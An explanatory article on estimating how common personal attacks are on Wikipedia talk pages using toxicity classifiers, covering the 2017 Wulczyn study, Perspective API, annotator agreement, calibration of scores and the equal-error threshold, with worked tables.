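# Measuring personal attacks on Wikipedia talk pages with toxicity classifiers, and the effect of the equal-error threshold

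## Talk pages, personal attacks and the ways a classifier can be wrong

A talk page is the discussion page attached to each Wikipedia article or user page, where editors write to one another. Most comments concern ordinary editing work, such as a doubtful source or a question about wording. A small share are abusive, and since 2017 several groups of researchers have tried to estimate that share. English Wikipedia alone has tens of millions of talk page comments, so the researchers use a classifier, a program that learns from examples people have already labelled. It gives each comment a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which is higher the more the comment resembles those that people labelled as attacks or as toxic. The researchers then choose a threshold and count every comment that scores above it as an attack. The count therefore depends on the threshold, and more than one threshold is defensible.

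### The pages and the rule

A talk page works like any other wiki page. An editor opens it, types below the previous remark, indents the reply with colons and signs with four tildes, which the software converts into a username and a date. MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, doesn't enforce these conventions, so a researcher who wants a list of separate comments has to reconstruct it. An article's talk page is for discussing the article. Users also have talk pages, where other editors can write to them, and *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) reports that most toxic comments are on user talk pages.

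Wikipedia's talk page guidelines place personal attacks first among the kinds of behaviour that can get an editor blocked. These attacks include insults such as "idiot" or "fascist", threats to have someone banned for disagreeing, threats of a lawsuit, and the posting of another editor's personal details. Other editors may delete a post that contains a personal attack, but generally not one that is merely rude, and "deletions of simple invective are controversial". The line between an attack and rudeness is therefore unclear, and anyone who counts attacks has to decide where to draw it. In practice, researchers have left that decision to paid annotators and treated the majority judgment as correct.

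### Why anyone wants a count

Wikipedia depends on volunteers, who can leave if they are harassed. In November 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, surveyed its contributors about harassment. Of the 3,845 participants, 38% were confident that they had experienced it and 15% were unsure, according to a summary in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate existing research on in-product communication and/or survey*. Participation was voluntary, and people with a bad experience to report had more reason to answer, so the results cannot be used to estimate how many editors in general are harassed or what share of comments are harassing.

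Wikipedia's public block records are not a reliable measure of personal attacks. Ryan McGrady, a researcher who studies social media platforms, analysed 20 million blocks on English Wikipedia for an academic study. In *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers* (Techdirt, 2026, republished from The Conversation), McGrady reports that automated blocks of proxy servers drove the sharp recent rise in blocks. When administrators blocked people, they increasingly gave broad reasons such as "disruption", which can cover an attack or nearly anything else. Insults that no administrator acted on do not appear in the records.

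A count also feeds directly into estimates of harm. Smirnov and colleagues took 57 million comments from user talk pages in six languages and compared editors who had received a toxic comment with similarly active editors who had received a harmless one. On English Wikipedia the first group lost about 1.2 more active days over the following 100 days. The team then multiplied the loss per person by the number of people who had received at least one toxic comment, and arrived at 265 human-years for the English edition. That number of people comes from a classifier and a threshold. If it is too high by half, so is the total. (The authors also allow that a wider quarrel may lie behind both the comment and the editor's withdrawal, which no improvement in counting would fix.)

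### Collecting the comments

A snapshot of the current talk pages misses many comments, because people usually remove attacks quickly and many editors clear their own user talk pages after reading the messages. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017) rejected snapshots for this reason. *WikiConv* (Hua, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil et al., 2018) later reconstructed 212 million actions on English talk pages, including new comments, edits, deletions and restorations, and found that a third of them are invisible in the final state of the pages. It also scored the comments with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that will close at the end of 2026, and checked how soon someone other than the author deleted each one. Nearly 33% of the toxic comments were deleted within a day, compared with over 82% of the severely toxic ones. These percentages depend on the classifier's scores,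 but the wide gap between them means that a snapshot misses a larger share of the worst attacks than of milder ones.

Wulczyn and colleagues worked from the revision history instead. Wikipedia keeps a copy of each page after every edit, except in rare cases where someone deletes a revision, for instance because it exposed personal information. Using a public copy of English Wikipedia released on 13 January 2016, the team compared each revision of a talk page with the one before it. They defined a comment as the text an edit added, stripped of formatting codes. This definition captures an attack even if it stayed on the page for only a minute. However, it also counts two replies saved together as one comment, and a later correction to an old remark as a separate comment. An attack that someone deletes and someone else restores should appear twice. Corrections and restorations are not negligible,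 since by Hua and colleagues' figures modifications make up 13% of all talk-page actions and restorations 3%.

The first pass produced 95.1 million comments, split almost evenly between user talk pages and article talk pages, the only two kinds studied. On inspection, between 20% and 50% of them, depending on the kind of page, were administrative notices generated by bots or templates. Removing the messages from bots left 75.7 million. A second filter, for common administrative templates that people post with little or no change, brought the total to 63.4 million, dating from 2004 to 2015. Everything the second filter removed came from user talk pages. After both filters, user talk pages kept 24.2 million of their original 47.3 million comments, and article talk pages kept 39.2 million of 47.8 million.

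The filtering affects every percentage that follows because it sets the denominator. Wulczyn and colleagues found that 0.9% of comments in a random sample of the corpus were attacks. If that rate holds for all 63.4 million comments, their published figures imply about 570,000 attacks. If the 31.7 million discarded messages were included and none of them were attacks, the rate would fall to 0.6% with the same number of attacks.

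### Why people cannot simply read them

Wulczyn and colleagues paid crowd workers, recruited through an online platform, to judge whether comments from part of the corpus contained a personal attack or harassment. In total, 4,053 workers labelled 115,737 comments, giving at least ten judgments on each and more than 1.1 million overall. Labelling the whole corpus to the same standard would have taken about 550 times as many judgments.

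A random sample is the usual solution to this kind of problem, and it works for estimating the overall rate. The team drew 37,611 comments at random, and a majority of the workers judged 0.9% of them, or roughly 340, to be attacks. By the standard formula for sampling error, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.0%, which is narrow enough for most purposes. But the sample is too small for finer questions. If the 340 attacks were spread evenly over the twelve years of the corpus, each year would have about 28, and the interval for a single year would run from about 0.6% to 1.2%. Attacks could rise by a third from one year to the next and the sample would probably not reveal it. The same problem affects questions about anonymous editors, newcomers or repeat offenders.

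Wulczyn and colleagues also sampled 78,126 comments that users made around the time administrators blocked them for personal attacks. Attacks were more common in this sample, at 16.9%, which makes it useful for training a classifier but not for estimating the general rate. The general rate is also low on GitHub, the site where programmers share and review code. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), 946 of 124,757 discussions counted as toxic, or about 0.76%. That figure is for whole conversations, so it isn't directly comparable with Wikipedia's general rate, but both are small.

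### Four outcomes and five rates

In an invented set of 10,000 comments, people judge 100 to be attacks. A classifier scores every comment, and a researcher flags those that score above 0.5, counting them as attacks. Each comment then falls into one of four cells.

| | People judge it an attack | People judge it harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.5 (flagged) | 56 true positives | 24 false positives | 80 |
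| Score of 0.5 or below (not flagged) | 44 false negatives | 9,876 true negatives | 9,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A true positive is an attack that scores above the threshold, and a false negative is an attack that scores below it. A false positive is a harmless comment that scores above the threshold and so is counted as an attack. The remaining harmless comments are true negatives.

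The *prevalence* is the true share of attacks as people judge them, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The *flagged share* is the share the classifier marks as attacks, here 80 out of 10,000, or 0.8%, and a researcher can measure it without human labels. Reporting the flagged share as the prevalence would understate the prevalence by a fifth in this example.

*Precision* is the share of flagged comments that are attacks, 56 out of 80, or 0.70. Moderators can use it to judge how far to trust a flag. *Recall*, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that are flagged, 56 out of 100, or 0.56. Researchers can use it to judge how much of the abuse the flags cover.

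The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, here 24 out of 9,900, or 0.24%. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which is the same 24 comments out of 80 flagged, or 30%.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is no help here. It is 99.3% in the example, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

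### Moving the threshold

The researcher can change the threshold without changing the scores. The same 10,000 invented comments give the following results at four thresholds.

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36 | 4 | 64 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 56 | 24 | 44 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24% | 0.8% |
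| 0.4 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 90 | 210 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2.12% | 3.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 20 false positives and makes nine in ten flags correct. It also misses 20 more real attacks, and the flagged share drops to less than half the prevalence. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches all but 10 of the attacks but also flags 210 harmless comments, which raises the flagged share to three times the prevalence.

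Raising the threshold can only lower recall or leave it unchanged, since a higher threshold never flags additional comments. Precision usually rises with the threshold, but it doesn't have to. A classifier that gave its highest scores to harmless jokes, for example, would become less precise at the highest thresholds. Wulczyn and colleagues report that their classifier's precision did rise steadily with the threshold.

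At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier makes 40 false positives and 40 false negatives. It flags exactly 1% of comments, although 80 of its 10,000 verdicts are wrong. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold where the two kinds of error are equal in number, which they call the equal-error threshold.

### What rarity does to a low false-positive rate

In the invented set, a classifier with a false-positive rate of only 1% would flag 99 of the 9,900 harmless comments. Even if it also caught all 100 attacks, about half of its flags would be wrong, because harmless comments outnumber attacks by 99 to 1.

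The general relation is short. Write *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Correct flags make up a share *p* × *r* of all comments, and wrong flags a share (1 − *p*) × *f*, so

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If recall stays at 0.56 and the false-positive rate at 0.24%, as at the 0.5 threshold, precision depends only on how common attacks are. Among comments like those of the blocked users, where 16.9% are attacks, precision would be 0.98. At the 1% prevalence of the invented set, it is 0.70. On a politer site, where one comment in a thousand is an attack, it would be 0.19, and about four in five flagged comments would not be attacks. Holding recall and the false-positive rate constant across such different groups is a simplification, since blocked users may well write more borderline comments than other people do. Even without that assumption,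 precision measured on a collection rich in attacks will nearly always overstate the classifier's precision on ordinary conversation.

The same pattern appears in the real data. At their chosen threshold, Wulczyn and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.0034, or roughly one harmless comment in 290, but a precision of only 0.63. If this false-positive rate, their recall of 0.63 and the prevalence of 0.9% all hold across the 63.4 million comments, the classifier correctly flags about 359,000 attacks, misses about 211,000 and wrongly flags about 214,000 harmless comments.

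## How a comment gets its toxicity score

The counts of correct and wrong flags above depend on scores from a model that Wulczyn and colleagues built for their 2017 study. A year later, Hua and colleagues used Perspective API, and Jigsaw has since replaced the model behind that service with a different kind. All three models return a score between 0 and 1, but they were trained on different labels, so a 0.8 from one is not equivalent to a 0.8 from another.

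### The question put to the workers

Each crowd worker saw the plain text of a comment and the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" The possible answers were an attack on the recipient ("you suck"), an attack on a third party ("Bob sucks"), a reported or quoted attack, another kind of attack, and no attack. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings on a set of 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Choosing by agreement is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it favours the wording people find easiest to answer over the one closest to Wikipedia's policy.

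The study only distinguished attacks from non-attacks. Quoted insults were one of the listed kinds of attack, so an editor who repeats an insult to complain about it may count as having made an attack. The project's published code, Wikipedia Detox, also trains separate models for attacks on the recipient and for aggression, but the counts of personal attacks come from the general attack model.

Workers first had to get at least 70% right on a test of ten questions, which excluded roughly the worst 2%. After that, one question in ten was another test question. The team also discarded judgments from anyone who had labelled the same comment both ways, and dropped comments that most workers marked as not being in English. These checks catch people who click at random, but they can't show whether careful workers and Wikipedia's own editors would agree on what counts as an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues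 call this perhaps the biggest challenge for their method, since they knew little about the 4,053 people whose judgments defined an attack.

The labelled comments came from the random sample and from a larger sample of comments by blocked users, for which the team took five comments around each block. In the pooled collection, 11.7% of comments are attacks, about 13 times the rate on ordinary talk pages. By these figures, the collection holds around 13,500 attacks, and all but about 340 come from the blocked users. The model therefore learned to recognise attacks almost entirely from the comments of users whom administrators had blocked.

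### How far the workers agreed

Wulczyn and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among judges with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means that the judges always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than they would by chance. The workers' alpha was 0.45, so they disagreed 55% as often as they would have by chance.

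Suppose that 12% of all individual judgments in the collection are "attack". Two judgments picked at random from the whole collection would then conflict about 21% of the time (2 × 0.12 × 0.88). With an alpha of 0.45, two judgments on the same comment would conflict a little under 12% of the time. That fits the paper's remark that most comments did not get a unanimous verdict. A single dissenter among ten workers makes a fifth of the pairs of judgments on that comment conflict.

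The figure is low but ordinary for this kind of work, and better training doesn't seem to raise it much. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, gave 1,000 tweets to five annotators, each with at least six weeks' experience of labelling hateful content and two further weeks of training. Using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, one annotator found 12 toxic tweets and another found 103. Their agreement, on a similar scale that also corrects for chance, was 0.37. (The five had only a one-sentence definition to go on, which left a good deal to their own judgment.)

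The majority label from ten workers can be reliable even when individual workers disagree, because their quirks partly cancel out. But their disagreement means that many comments have no obvious right answer, and Wulczyn and colleagues accounted for this in training.

### From text to a number

The model uses only the text of the comment. Wulczyn and colleagues left out the commenter's past behaviour and the surrounding discussion, partly so that anyone could test the model by typing in examples and partly so that it would work on other sites. The model breaks each comment into *n-grams*, which are short runs of consecutive words or characters, and records which ones occur but not where. The team tried runs of one or two words and runs of one to five characters.

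Models based on character sequences handle misspellings better than models based on whole words. "Idi0t" shares "id", "di" and "idi" with "idiot", whereas a whole-word model would need to have been trained on "idi0t" itself. Wulczyn and colleagues suspect that this is why the character models did better, since people often disguise or misspell expletives. Harmless words also affect the score, and "thank" was an important feature of the classifier, presumably because it lowers the score.

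The team compared two ways of turning n-grams into a score. Logistic regression gives each n-gram a weight, adds up the weights of those present and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, passes the same inputs through an intermediate layer, so the effect of one n-gram can depend on which others are present.

The labels also came in two forms. Under the usual approach, a comment that seven of ten workers called an attack gets the label 1, the same as a comment on which all ten agreed. The alternative is to use the share of workers, 0.7, as the label. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. For a label *y* and a score *s* it is

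−[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)].

For the comment that seven out of ten workers called an attack, the penalty under the majority label keeps falling as the score approaches 1. Under the share label, the penalty is smallest at a score of 0.7, where it is 0.61 (using natural logarithms), and it rises to 0.93 at a score of 0.95. A model trained on majority labels learns to estimate the probability that most workers would call a comment an attack, while a model trained on shares learns to estimate the fraction of workers who would.

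### Eight models and two measures

Wulczyn and colleagues compared eight combinations of two model types, two kinds of n-gram and two kinds of label. They split the labelled comments into training, development and test sets in the ratio 3:1:1, tuned each combination with 15 rounds of random search, and used the development set for the comparison.

| Model and input | AUC, majority labels | AUC, share labels | Spearman, majority labels | Spearman, share labels |
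|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 94.62 | 95.55 | 53.16 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 96.18 | 96.24 | 59.20 | 66.68 |
| Neural network, words | 95.25 | 96.15 | 56.11 | 66.33 |
| Neural network, characters | 95.90 | 96.59 | 58.77 | 68.17 |

AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment, with a tie counting as half. On the table's scale, random guessing would give 50 and a perfect ranking 100.

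The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a high AUC is no evidence that a score of 0.8 can be read as a probability or proportion of 80%. The AUC also doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, so it can be about 97 even though precision is only 0.63 at the study's chosen threshold.

Spearman's correlation measures how closely the ranking of comments by score matches their ranking by the share of workers who saw an attack. On the table's scale, 100 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. The correlation uses more of the workers' judgments than an AUC calculated from majority labels, which treats a comment with six votes out of ten the same as one with ten. Spearman's correlation is higher when the model scores the second comment above the first.

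Models trained on share labels outperformed those trained on majority labels in all four pairings. Their Spearman correlations were 7 to 12 points higher, which is unsurprising because the majority-label models were not trained on the shares. Their AUCs were also 0.06 to 0.93 points higher, even though AUC measures agreement with the majority. Training on how divided the workers were apparently helps a model predict the majority's judgment. The choice between logistic regression and the neural network mattered much less. When both were trained on characters and share labels, their AUCs differed by 0.35 points.

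### Level with three workers

An AUC of 96.59 is hard to judge without knowing how well people would do at the same task. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore had 8,000 comments from the test portion labelled 20 times each, half from the random sample and half from the blocked users. For every comment, they split the workers at random into two groups. Ten workers supplied the "truth", and the average vote of between one and ten others served as a human score to compare with the model's. They repeated this 25 times and averaged the results.

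| Who predicts the judgment of ten workers | AUC | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 88.54 | 53.58 |
| Three workers | 95.49 | 64.75 |
| Five workers | 97.13 | 68.27 |
| Ten workers | 98.53 | 71.11 |
| The model | 97.19 | 66.02 |

The model did better than three workers on both measures. It matched five workers on AUC, but five workers were clearly better on Spearman's correlation, so a cautious summary is that the model is as good as three workers. When ten workers predicted the judgments of ten others, their Spearman correlation was only 71, so the model's 66 is closer to the practical maximum than to the scale's maximum of 100.

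Part of the model's advantage over groups of three workers may come from its finer scale. Three workers can produce only four averages (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1), so many comments tie, and a tie earns half a point where a finer score might have earned a full point. Half the comments came from blocked users. If the two halves resembled the full samples, about 9% of the comments were attacks, ten times the ordinary rate, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the model and the workers would perform on the rare attacks in ordinary talk-page comments. The ratings treated as correct came from another group in the same pool of workers, so the test could not reveal a mistake that the whole pool shares.

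Wulczyn and colleagues ran this comparison with their best logistic regression, then scored the full corpus with what they call their best classifier, which is the neural network according to their table. The two models perform so similarly that the switch probably makes little difference.

### Perspective API and its definition of toxicity

Perspective grew out of a collaboration between Wulczyn, who worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, and Thain and Dixon, who were at Jigsaw. According to Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, the service's first model was an English-only alpha version that scored a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic.

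In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The 2017 study asked about personal attacks instead. "This whole article is a pile of crap" attacks nobody in particular, but many readers would find it rude enough to be toxic. A calmly worded threat of a lawsuit is a personal attack under Wikipedia's guidelines but may not be rude.

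Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, traced how Jigsaw made the labels, using interviews with people on the project and its code and documentation. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation it came from. Under their instructions, a comment could qualify as toxic by being rude or by being "otherwise somewhat likely" to drive a user away. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the public definition requires both, so the model learned a broader notion of toxicity than the one its users read about.

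Perspective also returns scores for other *attributes*: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. The severe toxicity model uses the same ratings as the main one but focuses on the "very toxic" end. For each of the other attributes, workers answered a yes-or-no question. Jigsaw built more models from the moderation tags of the *New York Times*, including one for attacks on an article's author and one for attacks on a fellow commenter. None of these attributes matches the 2017 study's category of personal attack. Researchers who use Perspective on talk pages have mostly relied on the general toxicity score, so strictly speaking they count toxic comments rather than personal attacks.

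### One name, several models

Perspective's design changed more than once, and the sixth version of its main toxicity model came out in August 2018. Rieder and Skop describe a system that first replaces each word with a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Neural networks then learn which combinations of these lists go with which labels. The system can therefore connect an insult with a synonym that never appeared in the labelled comments, which the n-gram model cannot do.

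Hua and colleagues used the service in that year, on Wikipedia data they had downloaded on 1 July, but do not give a version number. To set a threshold, they used a public collection of Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw had released for a competition on Kaggle, a site for data science contests. Jigsaw says 5,000 workers rated the collection's roughly 160,000 comments for toxicity. This is a different collection from the one labelled for personal attacks. At the chosen threshold, they measured 86% precision and 84% recall, far above the 63% of the 2017 model.

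Much of that gap may come from the test rather than the model. Its labels mark toxicity rather than attacks, and its mix of comments is different. Perspective's training data also included Wikipedia talk page comments, so the training and test data may overlap. Hartmann and colleagues argue more generally that toxicity benchmarks usually use the same labelling scheme as Perspective's training data, so good results show mainly that the model has learned the scheme.

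The later versions use a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes a single model for all languages, called a Charformer, which reads the raw bytes of the text instead of using a fixed vocabulary. In tests that included disguised spellings, hateful emoji, covert toxicity and text that switches between languages, it outperformed strong alternatives. Hartmann and colleagues report that it was trained on 38 million records and covers 18 languages. For languages with few labelled comments, Jigsaw machine-translated labelled English comments and kept the labels.

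Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, roughly 80 or 90 words of English, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. A talk page comment that spends two paragraphs on the reliability of a source and ends by calling the other editor a moron would get a score based only on its opening. This would lower recall, particularly on Wikipedia, where long arguments are common. The evidence for the limit dates from 2023, and it is unclear whether the 2018 version had it.

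| | 2017 attack model | Perspective in 2018 | Later Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people labelled | Personal attack or harassment | Toxicity | Toxicity |
| Training text | English Wikipedia comments | Comments from Wikipedia and other sources | Millions of comments from many sites, some machine-translated |
| What the model works on | Runs of characters | Words turned into lists of numbers | Raw bytes |
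| Type of model | Logistic regression or small neural network | Neural network | Multilingual transformer |
| Published threshold on Wikipedia | 0.425 | Set on the Kaggle labels | None common to all studies |

Jigsaw also updated its models without always announcing it, so two studies that both name Perspective may have used different instruments.

### What a score of 0.8 means

The 2017 model trained on the share of workers who called each comment an attack is meant to predict that share, so a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten workers would be expected to call the comment an attack. Jigsaw has explained Perspective's scores in the same way. Its documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, gives the example "You are an idiot", which might score 0.8 for toxicity because 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. ModsysML, a software project that reproduces Jigsaw's notes for developers,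 has a similar passage about a score of 0.9 and also describes the labels. Between three and ten raters tagged each comment, and a comment that six out of ten tagged as toxic got the label 0.6.

On this reading, the score measures how widely people would agree that a comment is toxic, not how severe the comment is, as Rieder and Skop stress. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

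Even a perfect prediction of the share of readers who would call a comment an attack is not the probability that the comment counts as one, because studies usually define an attack by majority vote. If each of ten readers independently has an 80% chance of calling a comment an attack, at least six will do so about 97% of the time, but if each has a 30% chance, at least six will do so only about 5% of the time. Averaging these scores to estimate prevalence therefore gives the average share of votes, which can differ from the share of comments that a majority would call attacks.

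Researchers dispute whether Perspective's published scores represent the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) describe the score as an estimated probability that people will perceive a comment as toxic, but also state that it has no meaning in absolute terms. Hartmann and colleagues cite Jigsaw's own technical notes from 2017, which describe how Jigsaw normalised (rescaled) the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix not found on any real talk page. They conclude that the scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.8 need not mean that 80% of such comments are toxic, or correspond to any other real-world quantity.

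The arithmetic shows how much the even split could matter. Suppose a score *s* really were the probability that a comment is toxic in an evenly split collection. If toxic and harmless comments each kept their usual spread of scores in a collection with prevalence *p*, the odds that the comment is toxic there would be

*s*/(1 − *s*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

For a score of 0.8, the first factor is 4. With the 0.9% prevalence in the random Wikipedia sample, the odds come to 0.036, or a probability of about 3.5%. With the 16.9% prevalence in the blocked users' sample, the probability is about 45%. These figures show the direction and possible size of the effect. They are not estimates for Perspective on Wikipedia, because Jigsaw never published the full details of its method.

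Vidgen and colleagues checked Perspective's scores against human judgment. They collected tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election and drew 50 from each band of scores 0.05 wide, 1,000 in all, so that high scores were as common as low ones. Five annotators labelled the tweets without seeing the scores. Tweets that scored about 0.7 had a probability of only 0.2 of being toxic by majority vote, and the probability that any one annotator would call a tweet toxic was also well below its score. Even so, Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 89.9 on the scale used above. The figure of 0.2 doesn't apply to Wikipedia, because these were political tweets, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the explanation that a score of 0.7 means seven readers in ten would object.

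The two accounts may describe different stages of the same process. The labels were shares of raters, so a model trained on them would at first produce something like a predicted share. Jigsaw then rescaled the output. As Vidgen and colleagues understand it, Jigsaw did this mainly to keep 0.8 useful as a cut-off for moderators each time it replaced the model. That would keep the score stable across versions but change its meaning.

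### Jigsaw's advice on thresholds

The notes reproduced by ModsysML recommend that social scientists who study harassment experiment with thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9. For filtering toxic text out of research data, they recommend 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. A site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. Jigsaw treats scores between 0.3 and 0.7 as uncertain. Vidgen and colleagues give 0.8 as the recommended value, and The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to commenting software for news sites, gives the same figure as the default. Nogara and colleagues put the usual range in research at 0.5 to 0.7.

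This advice doesn't fit well with the idea that a score of 0.8 means eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. If the scores were accurate shares of readers, a researcher who wanted the comments that most people find toxic would use 0.5. A higher threshold makes sense for a moderator who needs to limit false alarms, or if the published scores run high. The advice includes no estimate of recall, so a researcher can't use it to work out how much abuse a threshold of 0.7 would miss.

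When counting attacks, the meaning of a score of 0.8 matters less if the researcher chooses the threshold using labelled comments from the pages under study. Vidgen and colleagues report that Jigsaw rescaled its scores with isotonic regression, which never reverses the order of two comments. A threshold can therefore separate the comments much as it would have done before the rescaling. A researcher who takes 0.7 or 0.8 from the documentation, with no labels to check it against, is relying on what that score means.

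## The argument for the equal-error threshold

Wulczyn and colleagues used the labels on their random sample to choose the threshold that "strikes a balance between precision and recall", because "false positives are offset by false negatives" there. At that threshold, the classifier flags the same share of comments as the human annotators did, so the flagged share can serve as an estimate of the prevalence of personal attacks.

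The argument works because a total depends on how many comments the classifier flags, not on which ones. When the goal is only to count attacks, a harmless comment counted by mistake offsets a missed attack. The errors don't cancel in moderation, where deleting a harmless comment does nothing about an insult left on another page.

Researchers in quantification, the study of how to estimate the size of a class without necessarily classifying each item correctly, make the same point. Dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020) write in *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* that "misclassifications can nullify each other". Their toy example has 1,500 items, 1,000 of them positive. The classifier finds 830 of the positives, misses 170, and wrongly labels 170 of the 500 negatives as positive. Its accuracy is 77%, but it reports exactly 1,000 positives.

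Researchers call this kind of estimate *classify and count* because it uses the flagged share without adjustment. It has a poor reputation. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, notes that people who use it typically adjust the result afterwards, but that some researchers think a classifier trained specifically for counting could do without adjustment. Wulczyn and colleagues took a simpler approach, training their classifier in the ordinary way and choosing only the threshold to make the count accurate.

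### Why the totals agree

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The classifier flags TP + FP comments, and people judge TP + FN comments to be attacks. Both totals include TP, so they are equal exactly when FP = FN.

Precision is TP / (TP + FP) and recall is TP / (TP + FN). The numerators are the same, so if the classifier catches any attacks, precision equals recall exactly when the denominators match, which again means FP = FN. When precision equals recall, the flagged share therefore equals the prevalence in that sample. Sumpter (2023) points out in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* that people who study search engines call this threshold the break-even point or R-precision.

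Away from that threshold, dividing one definition by the other gives the size of the miscount:

flagged share / prevalence = recall / precision.

In the invented set of 10,000 comments, a threshold of 0.5 gave a recall of 0.56 and a precision of 0.70. Recall divided by precision is 0.8, so the share of comments flagged was a fifth lower than the true share of toxic comments. Hua and colleagues reported 84% recall and 86% precision on the Kaggle comments, so their threshold would have undercounted toxic comments in that collection by about 2%.

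The condition can also be written with the rates defined earlier. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, missed attacks make up a share *p*(1 − *r*) of all comments and false alarms a share (1 − *p*)*f*. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

(1 − *r*) / *f* = (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The left side is the rate at which the classifier misses attacks divided by the rate at which it flags harmless comments. The right side is the number of harmless comments per attack. On Wikipedia, harmless comments outnumber attacks by about 110 to 1, so the errors cancel only if the classifier's miss rate is about 110 times its false-flag rate.

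### Finding the threshold

The recipe needs no curves or formulas. The researcher draws a random sample of comments, has people label them, and counts the attacks. If there are *k* of them, the researcher sorts the sample by score and sets the threshold just below the *k*th highest score. The classifier then flags *k* comments in a sample that contains *k* attacks, so every harmless comment among them displaces exactly one real attack. (If several comments share the *k*th score, the match is only approximate.)

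Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, set the threshold the same way and call it "prevalence-matched". They write it as a quantile. If a share π of the labelled sample is positive, the threshold is the score that a share 1 − π of the sample falls below. For a prevalence of 0.9%, 99.1% of the sampled comments score below the threshold.

The threshold then stays fixed when the researcher scores the rest of the corpus. Yeste and Rosso contrast this with an older method that labels the top-ranked share of each new collection, which sets the number of flagged comments in advance. A fixed threshold flags more comments in a collection that has more high-scoring ones.

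The recipe needs a random sample of comments, because the number of attacks in the sample determines the threshold. Among the comments by blocked users, 16.9% are attacks, so the recipe would flag about one comment in six, and the resulting threshold would probably be too low for ordinary pages. The comments must also be new to the classifier, since a classifier usually does better on the examples it was trained on. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore set the threshold on comments they had kept out of training.

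Dos Reis and colleagues call the method circular and therefore impracticable, because finding the threshold at which the errors cancel requires knowing how many positives there are, which is the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. The labelled random sample partly solves this problem by supplying that number for the corpus it came from. But the sample already gives an estimate of the prevalence, so the classifier is useful mainly for finer questions, such as how attacks change from year to year.

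### The published errors on 100,000 comments

Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425, which gives the error figures quoted earlier (precision and recall of 0.63, a false-positive rate of 0.0034). They don't state the prevalence behind these figures, but false positives and false negatives are equal in number at this threshold, so the prevalence must be 0.0034 / (0.37 + 0.0034), or about 0.91%. This agrees with the 0.9% in the random sample, which confirms that the error figures describe ordinary comments. In the pooled collection, where 11.7% of comments are attacks, the same precision and recall would go with a much higher false-positive rate.

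On 100,000 ordinary comments, the figures work out as follows.

| | People judge it an attack | People judge it harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.425 (flagged) | 573 | 337 | 910 |
| Score of 0.425 or below (not flagged) | 337 | 98,753 | 99,090 |
| Total | 910 | 99,090 | 100,000 |

The classifier misses 337 of the 910 attacks and wrongly flags 337 other comments, so it also flags 910 comments in total. It therefore misses more than a third of the attacks, and more than a third of its flags are wrong.

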